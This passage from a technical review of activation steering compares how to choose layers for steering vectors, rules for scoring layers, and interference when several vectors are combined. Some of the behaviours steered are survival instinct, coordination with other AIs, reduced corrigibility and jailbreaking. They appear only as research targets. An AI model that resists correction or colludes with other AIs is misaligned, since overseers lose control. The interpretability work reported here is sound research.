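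Neither sweep equalised the relative strength in this way. Raj did so only in a separate experiment, which steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another. At a relative strength of 0.20, the average change in probability was about 0.036 near a depth of 0.42, just before the middle of the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. However, this experiment measured side effects rather than intended effects, and the averages combine four models whose best layers may differ.

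### The best layers by model and behaviour

The table gives the layers Raj selected, numbered from 0. Fractional depth is a layer's number divided by the last layer's number.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
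| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Fractional depth | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer varied less between behaviours than between Qwen and the other models. A good layer for one behaviour is therefore a reasonable starting point for another in the same model, but a new model needs its own sweep. A depth of 0.42 was the most common choice in the other three models, but in Qwen it would be layer 11, six layers before the earliest one selected.

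The result for Llama 2 7B matches earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Im and Li found that the effect in the 7B model grew up to about layer 13 and then declined. All three studies used similar questions and the same kind of vector, so their agreement is weak evidence about other behaviours or methods.

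Im and Li also compared four places within a layer from which to take the activations: the output of the attention mechanism, the output of the small network, and the residual stream after each of these is added. The stream at the end of the layer generally worked best.

Tan and colleagues also steered their Qwen model slightly past the middle, at a depth of 0.54, which is some further evidence that Qwen models need later layers.

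### Language works best earlier than conciseness

The best depth also depends on what the vector is meant to change. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for the output language, for complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) and for conciseness. It tested each vector at four layers per model, using free-text responses. The language score combined the share of responses in the target language with their relevance to the prompt. The conciseness score combined relevance with how much shorter the response became.

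The table shows the layers they selected.

| Model | Layers in the model | Language | Jailbreaking and conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 12 | 28 |

Language steering therefore worked best about a fifth of the way through the model, and jailbreaking and conciseness a little before the middle. Kang and colleagues used the same relative positions for all the models, even where another layer did slightly better. In Qwen2.5-32B, jailbreaking and conciseness both scored slightly higher at layer 44 (depth 0.70), which resembles Raj's result for the smaller Qwen model. In Qwen2.5-14B, both scored best at layer 22.

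The best depth for steering language is uncertain because the best layer was the earliest of the four tested, so a still earlier one might work better. The comparison between layers is also affected by steering strength. Kang and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and tried the same five coefficients at every layer, which gives a weaker relative push where the residual stream has a larger norm. They also found that, before scaling, the language vectors grew sharply with depth while the conciseness vectors stayed short. A shift of 8 units therefore covers less of the distance between two languages at later layers. This could partly explain why language steering scored close to zero at every coefficient at the last of the four layers. The test did allow for some of this growth, since the largest coefficient was eight times the smallest.

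### The usual explanation

The usual explanation for the success of middle layers is that steering too early fails because the model has not yet formed the concept or because later layers correct the change, and that steering too late leaves the model too little computation to act on the change.

The best evidence that early layers lack the concept comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who plotted the activations of their contrastive examples along two principal components at each layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal examples separated visibly by behaviour at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Other behaviours also became separable about a third of the way through the model, a few layers before the best steering layer.

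This timing fits the explanation, but a direction can exist at an earlier layer without showing up in two principal components. The examples could also become separable without the model using the difference. The result for language also fits if models represent a text's language at earlier layers than more abstract properties, which seems plausible because the language is apparent from the words themselves.

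Steering very late in the model should fail on questions with lettered answers. Suppose a vector added after the last layer raises the logit of A relative to B by 0.5. Apart from the effects of the final normalisation, it does so on every question. If A is the intended answer on half the questions and B on the other half, the vector helps on one half and hurts equally on the other, so its average effect is zero. The model needs further layers to combine the vector with the question and determine which letter matches the behaviour. A sweep over layers on such questions will therefore find little effect at the end of the model, even for a vector that represents the behaviour perfectly.

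The argument is weaker for free text, where a late vector can directly raise the probability of related words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this effect at the final layer. But late steering also did worse on free text in AxBench, where the mean difference scored only about half as much at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B as at layer 20, even though Wu and colleagues tuned the strength.

### Steering before the concept has formed

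A steering vector can work at a layer before the model forms its own representation of the concept. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which represent a task such as translation and come from the outputs of selected attention heads. They gave the models ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for cat. They then added a function vector at the last token of the prompt to restore the task.

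The experiments used one task, layer and coefficient per model, chosen because they gave a strong effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the task was changing verbs from present to past, with the vector added at layer 7. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was English-to-Spanish translation, with the vector added at layer 8. The attention heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, so steering was effective several layers before the ones that normally produce these signals. One possible reason is that the residual stream carries the added vector up to the layers that can use it.

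Shih and colleagues tested whether the vector recreates the activation that the model would have had with correct examples. They measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, on 64 new prompts per model. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations at the steered layer and every later one with those from the correct prompt. An effect of 1 in the table equals the average gain from this replacement.

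| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, calibrated size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| *Other directions at the function vector's calibrated length* | | |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change | 0.613 | 0.085 |
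| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Substituting the activation from the correct prompt at one layer had almost no effect. The function vectors worked only at a much larger size, 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. A vector can therefore work without reproducing the model's natural activation at the steered layer. The task information may not have reached the last token by layer 7 or 8, though Shih and colleagues note that the model could also spread it over several positions or layers.

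The control results differed between the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task had a large effect, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, three vectors of the same length but different directions worked at least as well, including the function vector for a different task. A large effect at a given layer is therefore not enough to show that the vector represents the intended concept there.

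### Adding a vector and removing it later

If the next few layers use a steering vector to build a lasting representation of the task, the vector itself should soon become unnecessary. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction removed the vector but left everything the layers in between had written to the residual stream in response.

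The test covered seven vectors in each model, drawn from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the model. The earliest subtraction that left much of the effect intact was at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama, depending on the vector. The vector evidently had to stay in the residual stream for much of the model's depth, which supports the idea that late steering leaves too few layers to use it.

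Subtracting comparison directions began to have lasting effects at much earlier layers, 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. Shih and colleagues describe these depths as similar to the later ones, although the ranges do not overlap. The difference suggests that a large push can permanently disturb the computation at much earlier layers than those where it begins to have a lasting effect specific to the task.

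In a supplementary test, adding the vector only after the final layer had effects of −0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shih and colleagues draw no conclusions from this set of tests because the length of one control vector fell outside their tolerance. This does not obviously affect the final-layer result, which again suggests that the vectors work only when later layers process them.

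Another experiment asked whether the vector acts as a general signal for the correct answer. The researchers kept the task the same but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the logarithm of label 0's probability relative to label 1's when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. They separated these effects into two parts:

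S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is positive if the vector favours whichever label is correct, while T measures a preference for one label regardless of its meaning. In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094, so the vectors pushed toward label 1 both when it was wrong (g₀ = −1.41) and, less strongly, when it was correct (g₁ = −0.78). In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. The models could therefore use the new labels, but the vectors did not favour the correct one.

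Editing an activation can change a fact that later layers then use correctly. Shih and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. At layer 12, they changed the internal value of one part of the current state without changing the text. Under one set of rules, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

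This experiment also shows that an edit can be made at too late a layer. Blocking a single attention link in layer 22, through which the model reads the current state, removed 94% of the effect. An edit to the same token above layer 22 could not act through that link. Under a second set of rules, the effect depended on several links between layers 19 and 25, so the cut-off was less sharp.

### Models that recover from steering

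The idea that later layers correct for steering applied at earlier ones is harder to test. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a visible kind of correction, where a model abandons an off-topic answer and starts again while the steering continues. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them toward unrelated sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, they aimed for a steering strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

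In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. It recovered, meaning that its last attempt scored higher than its first, in 3.8% of all steered responses. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the effect is not specific to vectors from sparse autoencoders. These figures count only explicit restarts, because the judge could not reliably detect a gradual return to the topic.

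McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model was reacting to the added vector or to its own text. They gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. The copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. Its response improved in about 95% of these restarts, compared with about half for the steered model. Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful restart less likely.

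After a restart, the model stays on topic partly because it has recent on-topic text to continue. Text steered from the start of the response scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered text that continued an on-topic opening written without steering scored 30.4, and text that followed a natural restart scored 54.5. About half of the improvement therefore came from this context. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which may provide better context than an ordinary opening, or from internal processes during the restart that counteract the steering.

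There is some evidence for such processes. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features did not lower it. Prompting the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting had a larger effect, raising the rate to 14.8%.

In these results, the model recovers over many tokens, after it has written something irrelevant. None of them shows that later layers cancel a vector while the model computes a single token. The recovery is still a problem when judging a steering setting from short outputs, because the model may return to its original course later in the response.

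McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80, but added them at layer 33 because this gave clearer examples of recovery. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could bias the findings, though they chose it before the main experiments that switched features off.

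The difference in steering depth complicates the comparison between models. The researchers steered the 70B model at about 41% of its depth, but three of the four smaller models at about 60%. If earlier steering allows more correction, part of the 70B model's higher recovery rate could come from the layer rather than the model's size. They steered the fourth smaller model, Gemma-2-27B, at 48% of its depth, after finding less recovery at a later layer. It still recovered in fewer than 1% of responses, which suggests that depth isn't the whole explanation.

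## Rules for selecting the layer

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each candidate and measure the behaviour on validation questions. In a model with 32 layers, the two-stage sweep in *How Far Can You Steer?* covers 118 different nonzero settings. Testing each setting on 300 sycophancy questions takes 35,400 runs of the model. Each run is short if the question has two lettered answers, but a free-text question needs a full response and a judge's rating. The search can also account for side effects. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) scored candidate layers and token positions by both behavioural effect and the KL shift on unrelated prompts.

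Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, consider single-layer search easy but its benefits limited, and note that the number of combinations grows rapidly when steering at several layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three, and an 80-layer model has 82,160 sets of three. If each of three layers in the 32-layer model can have any of eight coefficients, there are about 2.5 million settings. A greedy search of that model, which fixes the best single layer before looking for a second and then a third, needs only 93 tests at one coefficient, but it can miss layers that work well only together.

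Several researchers have therefore proposed scores that need no steering runs. These scores use only the activations of the contrastive examples, which are already needed to build the vectors.

### Separability, opposite signs and agreement

The simplest score is class separability, or how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering direction relative to their spread. Sun and colleagues use

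D = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between the class means along the direction and W is the variance within the classes. If the means are a distance g apart and each class has standard deviation s, B is g²/4 and W is s². Dividing through by s² gives

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

where d′ = g/s is the discriminability index from earlier. Ranking layers by D is therefore the same as ranking them by d′, provided both use the same activations. The reasoning is that a layer where the classes overlap may not represent the behaviour clearly enough to steer it.

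*Selective Steering* instead keeps every layer that satisfies

(μ₊ · u)(μ₋ · u) < 0

so the class means must have components of opposite sign along a direction u. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful and harmless prompts both had components near zero in the early layers, then clearly separated ones with opposite signs in the middle layers. The separation weakened toward the end. The paper argues that steering the layers without this separation disturbs the text for little benefit.

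This test depends on where zero lies as well as on the gap between the classes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 at two layers. The first layer has class means of 5 and 1 and fails the test, although its d′ is 8. The second has means of 0.1 and −0.1 and passes with a d′ of only 0.4. The position of zero matters for *Selective Steering*, which rotates activations around the origin. It matters much less for addition, which moves every activation by the same amount.

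LayerNavigator adds a second term to separability:

S = D + C

C measures how closely the displacements agree, as the average cosine between each displacement and the steering vector. This measure helped predict earlier how reliably a vector works. A layer scores highly if the classes are far apart and most pairs differ in a similar direction. Both terms have a maximum of 1, but nothing in the formula justifies weighting them equally.

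*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* scores each layer by the alignment of activations at the end of the prompt, just before the response, because these show more clearly where a useful direction emerges. It builds the vectors from activations averaged over the response, which steer better. Layers with high alignment often allowed strong steering at a suitable coefficient, and the best region of the model depended on the concept. The score can narrow the search for a layer, but the user still has to find the coefficient.

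### The length of a spanning tree

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose scoring the spread of the displacements. They treat each displacement as a point and connect all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is its total length:

L = sum of the lengths of the tree's edges

TopoSteer selects the layers with the longest trees. Before measuring the trees, it divides each entry of the activations by its standard deviation over all the examples, so that entries with large values do not dominate.

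Suppose that two layers have the same steering vector, (4, 0), and that each has four contrastive pairs. In every pair, the positive activation is half the displacement and the negative activation is minus half the displacement. The displacements are (5, 1), (5, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1) at layer A, and (7, 3), (7, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3) at layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class means | 4 | 4 |
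| Standard deviation within each class, along the vector | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Separability, D | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Agreement, C | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| LayerNavigator score, D + C | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| Spanning-tree length, L | 6 | 18 |

The displacements form a square at each layer, with sides of 2 at layer A and 6 at layer B. The tree consists of three sides, so its length is 6 at layer A and 18 at layer B. LayerNavigator therefore selects layer A and TopoSteer selects layer B. Standardising the entries first changes the tree lengths to 5.9 and 8.8, so layer B still has the longer tree. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that L rises and D falls when the class means stay fixed and all the variation within the classes grows by the same factor.

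The argument against separability is that the steering vector is an average of the displacements within pairs, so a score should describe those displacements instead of the two classes. For example, topic can vary widely between pairs but be the same within each pair. This variation increases the spread within each class and lowers the separability score D, even though topic cancels out of every displacement.

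This is a good reason to measure the displacements, but not to favour layers where they are widely spread. The theorem shows that the two scores can disagree, but it doesn't show which one identifies the better layer. At layer B, half of the displacements are more than 45° from the steering vector, and low agreement of this kind was associated with unreliable steering in the comparison of datasets described earlier.

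The length of the tree also does not depend on the steering vector, because adding the same amount to every displacement leaves the distances between the points unchanged. A layer with no trace of the behaviour could therefore score highly if its displacements were scattered widely around zero. Standardisation lowers the scores of layers where the behaviour is clear, because a large gap between the class means increases the overall standard deviation by which the method divides.

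A tree can also be long because one edge joins two distant groups of displacements. The average then falls between the groups and represents neither. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the longest edge's share of the total length to detect such cases.

### The answer-letter axis

Their own data contained two such groups because of the answer format. In each pair, the same question ended with "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other, and each was the answer showing the behaviour in half of the pairs. They model a displacement as

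d = ±t + b

where t is half the difference between the two answers' activations and b comes from the behaviour. The sign is positive when "Yes" shows the behaviour and negative when "No" does. With equal numbers of both, t cancels from the steering vector, but it still pushes the displacements into two groups. In Llama 8B, cutting the longest edge of the tree produced the same two groups of 350 at all 32 layers.

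This answer-letter axis (an answer-word axis in this dataset) can distort both scores. To measure the distortion, Nguyen and colleagues removed the component along t from the activations. Removing it increases D only if

λ > ε²

where ε is the cosine between the steering direction and t, and λ is the fraction by which the within-class variance along the steering direction falls. With a cosine of 0.2, for instance, the removal costs 4% of the between-class variance, so the within-class variance has to fall by more than 4% for D to rise.

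For alliance building, one of the six behaviours, the removal left the same five layers with the longest trees. It moved LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's on one behaviour and further away on the other five, so the two methods still disagreed.

### How the rules compare

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules on five instruction-tuned models and six behaviours: conscientiousness, following a religion, self-awareness, self-improvement, alliance building and maximising impact. For each behaviour, they computed raw mean differences from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 questions. They steered at one, two or three layers with a coefficient of 1 at each. A second version of TopoSteer scales every displacement to length 1 before building the tree, so the tree depends only on the displacements' directions. As a baseline, they chose layers at random from the middle third of the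 model.

The table gives the probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over the six behaviours and the three layer counts.

| Model | No steering | Random middle layers | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
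| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

The TopoSteer paper reports that its method beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Those counts match the results for the unit-length version. The standard version, which the paper presents as the main method, won seven, tied one and lost seven.

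The large gains all come from the unit-length version on Qwen 3B. Averaged over the other four models, the unit-length version beat LayerNavigator by only half a point. On Qwen 7B and 32B, every rule scored within 1.3 points of no steering, however many layers it selected. This is partly because there was little room for improvement. Without steering, Qwen 32B already scored 98% on self-awareness and 96% on conscientiousness. But it scored only 61% on following a religion, and the rules improved that by at most 2.5 points.

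On Qwen 3B, the unit-length version mostly selected the last three of the model's 36 layers, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 26. For conscientiousness with three layers, the aligned answer had a probability of 85% with the unit-length version and 52% with LayerNavigator, compared with 69% without steering. This result is surprising because, as the previous section explained, a vector added in the last few layers has little chance to interact with the question.

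One possible explanation is that late steering corrected a bias toward one answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 when "Yes" shows the behaviour, but gives "No" only 0.40 when "No" does, so the average is 0.695. A vector that raises the logit of "No" by 2 relative to "Yes" on every question changes these probabilities to 0.93 and 0.83, and the average rises to 0.88. The model would appear more conscientious, but it would only have become more likely to answer "No". The reported averages are consistent with either this or a real change in behaviour.

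The comparison also used the same coefficient at every layer, so it may mix the effects of depth and steering strength, like the layer sweeps in the previous section.

### Reading the behaviour and steering it

Separability measures how well a layer's activations can be read along the steering direction, so the separability column shows whether the best layers for reading are also the best for steering. In 10 of the 15 comparisons, the most separable layers did worse than random layers from the middle third, though once by only 0.01 points. They did better on Llama 3B and slightly better on Qwen 7B. On Qwen 3B, steering at the most separable layers lowered the score by 3 to 8 points compared with not steering.

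This is fairly direct evidence against choosing a layer by separability alone. It doesn't quite test choosing the layer with the best probe, because a trained classifier might detect the behaviour best at a different layer. Hundia and colleagues' results are more favourable to separability, since d′ helped them choose a layer for steering free text.

McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 with features from an autoencoder trained at layer 50. No autoencoder trained at layer 33 was available, so they could not compare features read from the two layers.

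The best layer for reading a behaviour could plausibly differ from the best layer for steering it. Whether a behaviour is readable at a layer depends on what the earlier layers have computed, while the effect of steering there depends on what the later layers do with the change steering makes. Separability can therefore help exclude layers where the behaviour has not yet emerged, but it provides no information about the layers that follow.

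### Steering at several layers

A user who steers at several layers can add each layer's own vector, as Nguyen and colleagues do, or the same vector everywhere. *Selective Steering* uses one direction throughout, chosen from the mean differences of all the layers. It takes the one with the highest average cosine with the others:

u = the direction d_k with the largest (1/n) × [cos(d_k, d₁) + … + cos(d_k, dₙ)]

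where n is the number of layers. For example, if three directions have cosines of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.8 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third, their averages are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.77, counting each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. The method selects the second. Using it at the third layer would move activations along that layer's own direction by only 0.8 times the magnitude.

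Steering at more layers does not reliably work better. With LayerNavigator on Llama 3B, the average probability rose from 73.8% with one layer to 81.4% with two, then fell to 75.1% with three. The coefficient was 1 at every layer, so the total steering strength grew with each added layer. The drop could come from too much total steering rather than from a poor third layer.

Steering at extra layers also reduced fluency in some models. On Qwen 32B, steering at three layers chosen by standard TopoSteer raised average perplexity from 3.7 to 7.9 and increased the behaviour by 1 point. Steering at three random middle layers raised perplexity only to 4.2. Perplexity barely changed on the Llama models. Steering at three layers with conscientiousness vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points on Llama 3B and by less than 2 on the other models.

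*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related method that changes selected neurons instead of adding a vector. Intervening at all 36 layers lowered accuracy from 31.56% to 29.41%. Intervening only at the 21 layers that had each helped on validation data raised it to 32.92%, a gain of 1.36 points, which is not much more than the 1.17 points from the best single layer in validation.

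Steering at one layer changes the activations at every later one, so vectors and scores computed on the unsteered model may no longer be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried steering in sequence with re-extraction:

1. Select the best layer and add its vector.
2. Run all the contrastive examples again with that vector in place.
3. Recompute the vectors and scores, then select the next layer.

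Recomputing the mean difference for each layer takes one pass through the examples per layer instead of a single pass. It lowered the final score in 21 of 30 comparisons across LayerNavigator and the two versions of TopoSteer, usually by less than a point. The small effect makes sense if both texts in a pair receive the same added vector, because the vector then cancels when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. The recomputed mean difference changes only to the extent that the layers in between respond differently to the two texts.

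### Choosing a layer for each input

The rules so far select the same layers for every input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) proves that the best layer can vary between inputs, using an artificial model with only four tokens.

The best layer for steering can depend on the input, as a simple case shows. Suppose one entry of the activation has the value x at layer 1, and the model computes the larger of 3x and 0 to get its value at layer 2. If x = 1, the earlier layer is better, because adding 1 at layer 1 raises the layer 2 value from 3 to 6, while adding 1 at layer 2 raises it only to 4. If x = −2, the later layer is better, because adding 1 at layer 2 raises the value from 0 to 1, while adding 1 at layer 1 has no effect, since 3 × (−1) is still negative.

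Gadgil and colleagues measured the steerability of each input at every layer, using 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from Tan and colleagues. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each input's best layer raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer requires knowing the intended answer. Taking the best of 32 or 40 results for each input would also raise the average even if the differences between layers were random.

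Where to Steer (W2S) predicts the layer from the prompt alone. Its training data pairs each prompt with the layer where steerability is highest. A separate text-embedding model converts the prompt into a vector, and a small neural network learns to predict the layer from that vector. For a new prompt, W2S adds the predicted layer's steering vector at the last token. Collecting the training data takes no more compute than searching for a fixed layer, since both require steering at every layer.

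The table compares W2S with the best fixed layer for each behaviour. The researchers tested it with ordinary mean differences and with Learn to Steer (L2S), in which another network predicts a separate steering vector for each input.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Steerable inputs, fixed layer | Steerable inputs, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean difference | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
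| Llama, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, mean difference | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 | 87.5% | 91.8% |

With mean-difference vectors, W2S raised steerability by 19% on Llama and 12% on Qwen, well short of the upper limits. Adapting the vector to each input at a fixed layer helped more than adapting only the layer, and doing both worked best. The predictor was only moderately accurate, but Gadgil and colleagues note that the second- or third-best layer for an input can still beat the fixed one.

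W2S also improved the average when the prompts included text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although its predictor was trained without such text. This held in all 16 combinations of model, vector and type of added text. W2S improved results on the newer Qwen3-32B too.

Part of the gain on multiple-choice questions could come from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors work better when the intended answer has a particular letter. If that letter differs between layers, a predictor that can infer the intended answer from the prompt could select a layer where the vector works better for that answer's letter.

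Gadgil and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence from their tests with written responses about truthfulness and safety, where W2S raised average steerability in seven of eight comparisons. The tests measured how much steering changed the probabilities of responses that do and don't show the behaviour. Here too, steering can fail on many inputs even when the average improves. For safety in Llama with L2S, W2S raised average steerability from −0.06 to 0.33, but only 47% of the inputs were steerable.

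They also tried steering at the two or three layers that the predictor ranked highest. On the multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with mean differences, and one layer worked best with L2S. On written responses, two or three layers generally did better than one.

W2S-Multi (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) ranks the layers for each input and steers at several of them. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it reached an average probability of 81.3% for the intended answer, compared with 78.9% for standard TopoSteer. The whole test took an average of 15.9 minutes per model with W2S-Multi and 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer, because W2S-Multi has to steer at every layer on 200 labelled validation questions per behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues left the unit-length version of TopoSteer out of this comparison, but it averages 81.5% in their main results because of its high score on Qwen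 3B.

Avoiding validation runs therefore saved about seven and a half minutes for six behaviours, which is little for someone who has labelled questions with short answers. A rule based only on activations also cannot detect when steering at the selected layers makes the behaviour worse, as it did on Qwen 3B. Such rules are more useful when each test requires long responses and a judge, or when there are too many combinations of layers to try.

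## What happens when several vectors are added together

A user who wants two behaviours at once can add a steering vector for each. One vector may then change the effect of the other. This is called interference, and some of it follows from simple geometry.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two vectors scaled to length 1, let c be their cosine, and let the user add a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. The activation then moves

- a₁ + c·a₂ along u₁
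- a₂ + c·a₁ along u₂

The table shows the movement along each vector, in the intended direction, when both have a magnitude of 1.

| Cosine | Adding both | Adding one, subtracting the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

When two vectors are similar, adding both moves the activation too far along each, as in the introductory example. If their cosine is 0.87, adding one and subtracting the other nearly cancels the movement. To move the activation by the full 1 along each, the user would have to multiply both vectors by 7.7, which gives the combined vector a magnitude of 3.9.

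### Unequal lengths and growing totals

Raw mean differences also vary in length, and a long vector can overwhelm a short one. Suppose a user adds two vectors with lengths of 2 and 5 and a cosine of −0.45, each with a coefficient of 1. The activation moves 5 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.1 units along the longer vector but 2 − 0.45 × 5 = −0.25 units along the shorter one, which is slightly away from the behaviour the shorter vector was meant to promote.

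Scaling both vectors to length 1 prevents this reversal, but the user still has to choose the coefficients together, because changing either one alters the movement along both vectors. Testing every combination of five coefficients for each of three vectors takes 125 tests.

The total magnitude also grows with the number of vectors. For K vectors of length 1, with the same cosine c between every pair, it is

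√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Five vectors of magnitude 1 add up to a total magnitude of 2.24 if they are at right angles, and 3.77 if their pairwise cosines are 0.46. If a model's text degrades above a relative strength of 0.20, five vectors of equal strength at right angles can have only 0.09 each. Averaging the vectors keeps the total small, but it moves the activation only a fifth as far along each one as adding them would.

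### Measurements on tones and traits

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between tone vectors in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. The vectors for the same pair of tones could be nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the choice of layer also determines how the vectors overlap.

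For a separate set of personality traits, the vectors differed most in length at layer 7, where the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. This ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also varied by layer. Coefficients that balance the traits at one layer may therefore not balance them at another.

The vectors for most of the 13 traits had small cosines with one another. The exceptions mostly made sense, such as the cosine of 0.76 between deception and dishonesty. The honesty and dishonesty vectors had a cosine of only about −0.52, so they are not exact opposites, and subtracting the dishonesty vector is not the same as adding the honesty vector.

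Vectors for other sets of traits may have larger cosines with one another. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Bhandari and colleagues that steering directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another geometrically. The paper builds a vector directly from examples of the combined target. This avoids assuming that the separate vectors add up correctly, but it requires new examples for each combination.

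Ghasemi and colleagues also tested plain sums as a baseline for their method, which rotates activations instead. They steered toward every combination of one, two or three from a set of five tones and a set of five traits. For each combination, they searched for the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. A judge model scored each target from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the average score rose over the unsteered model.

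| Model and targets | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

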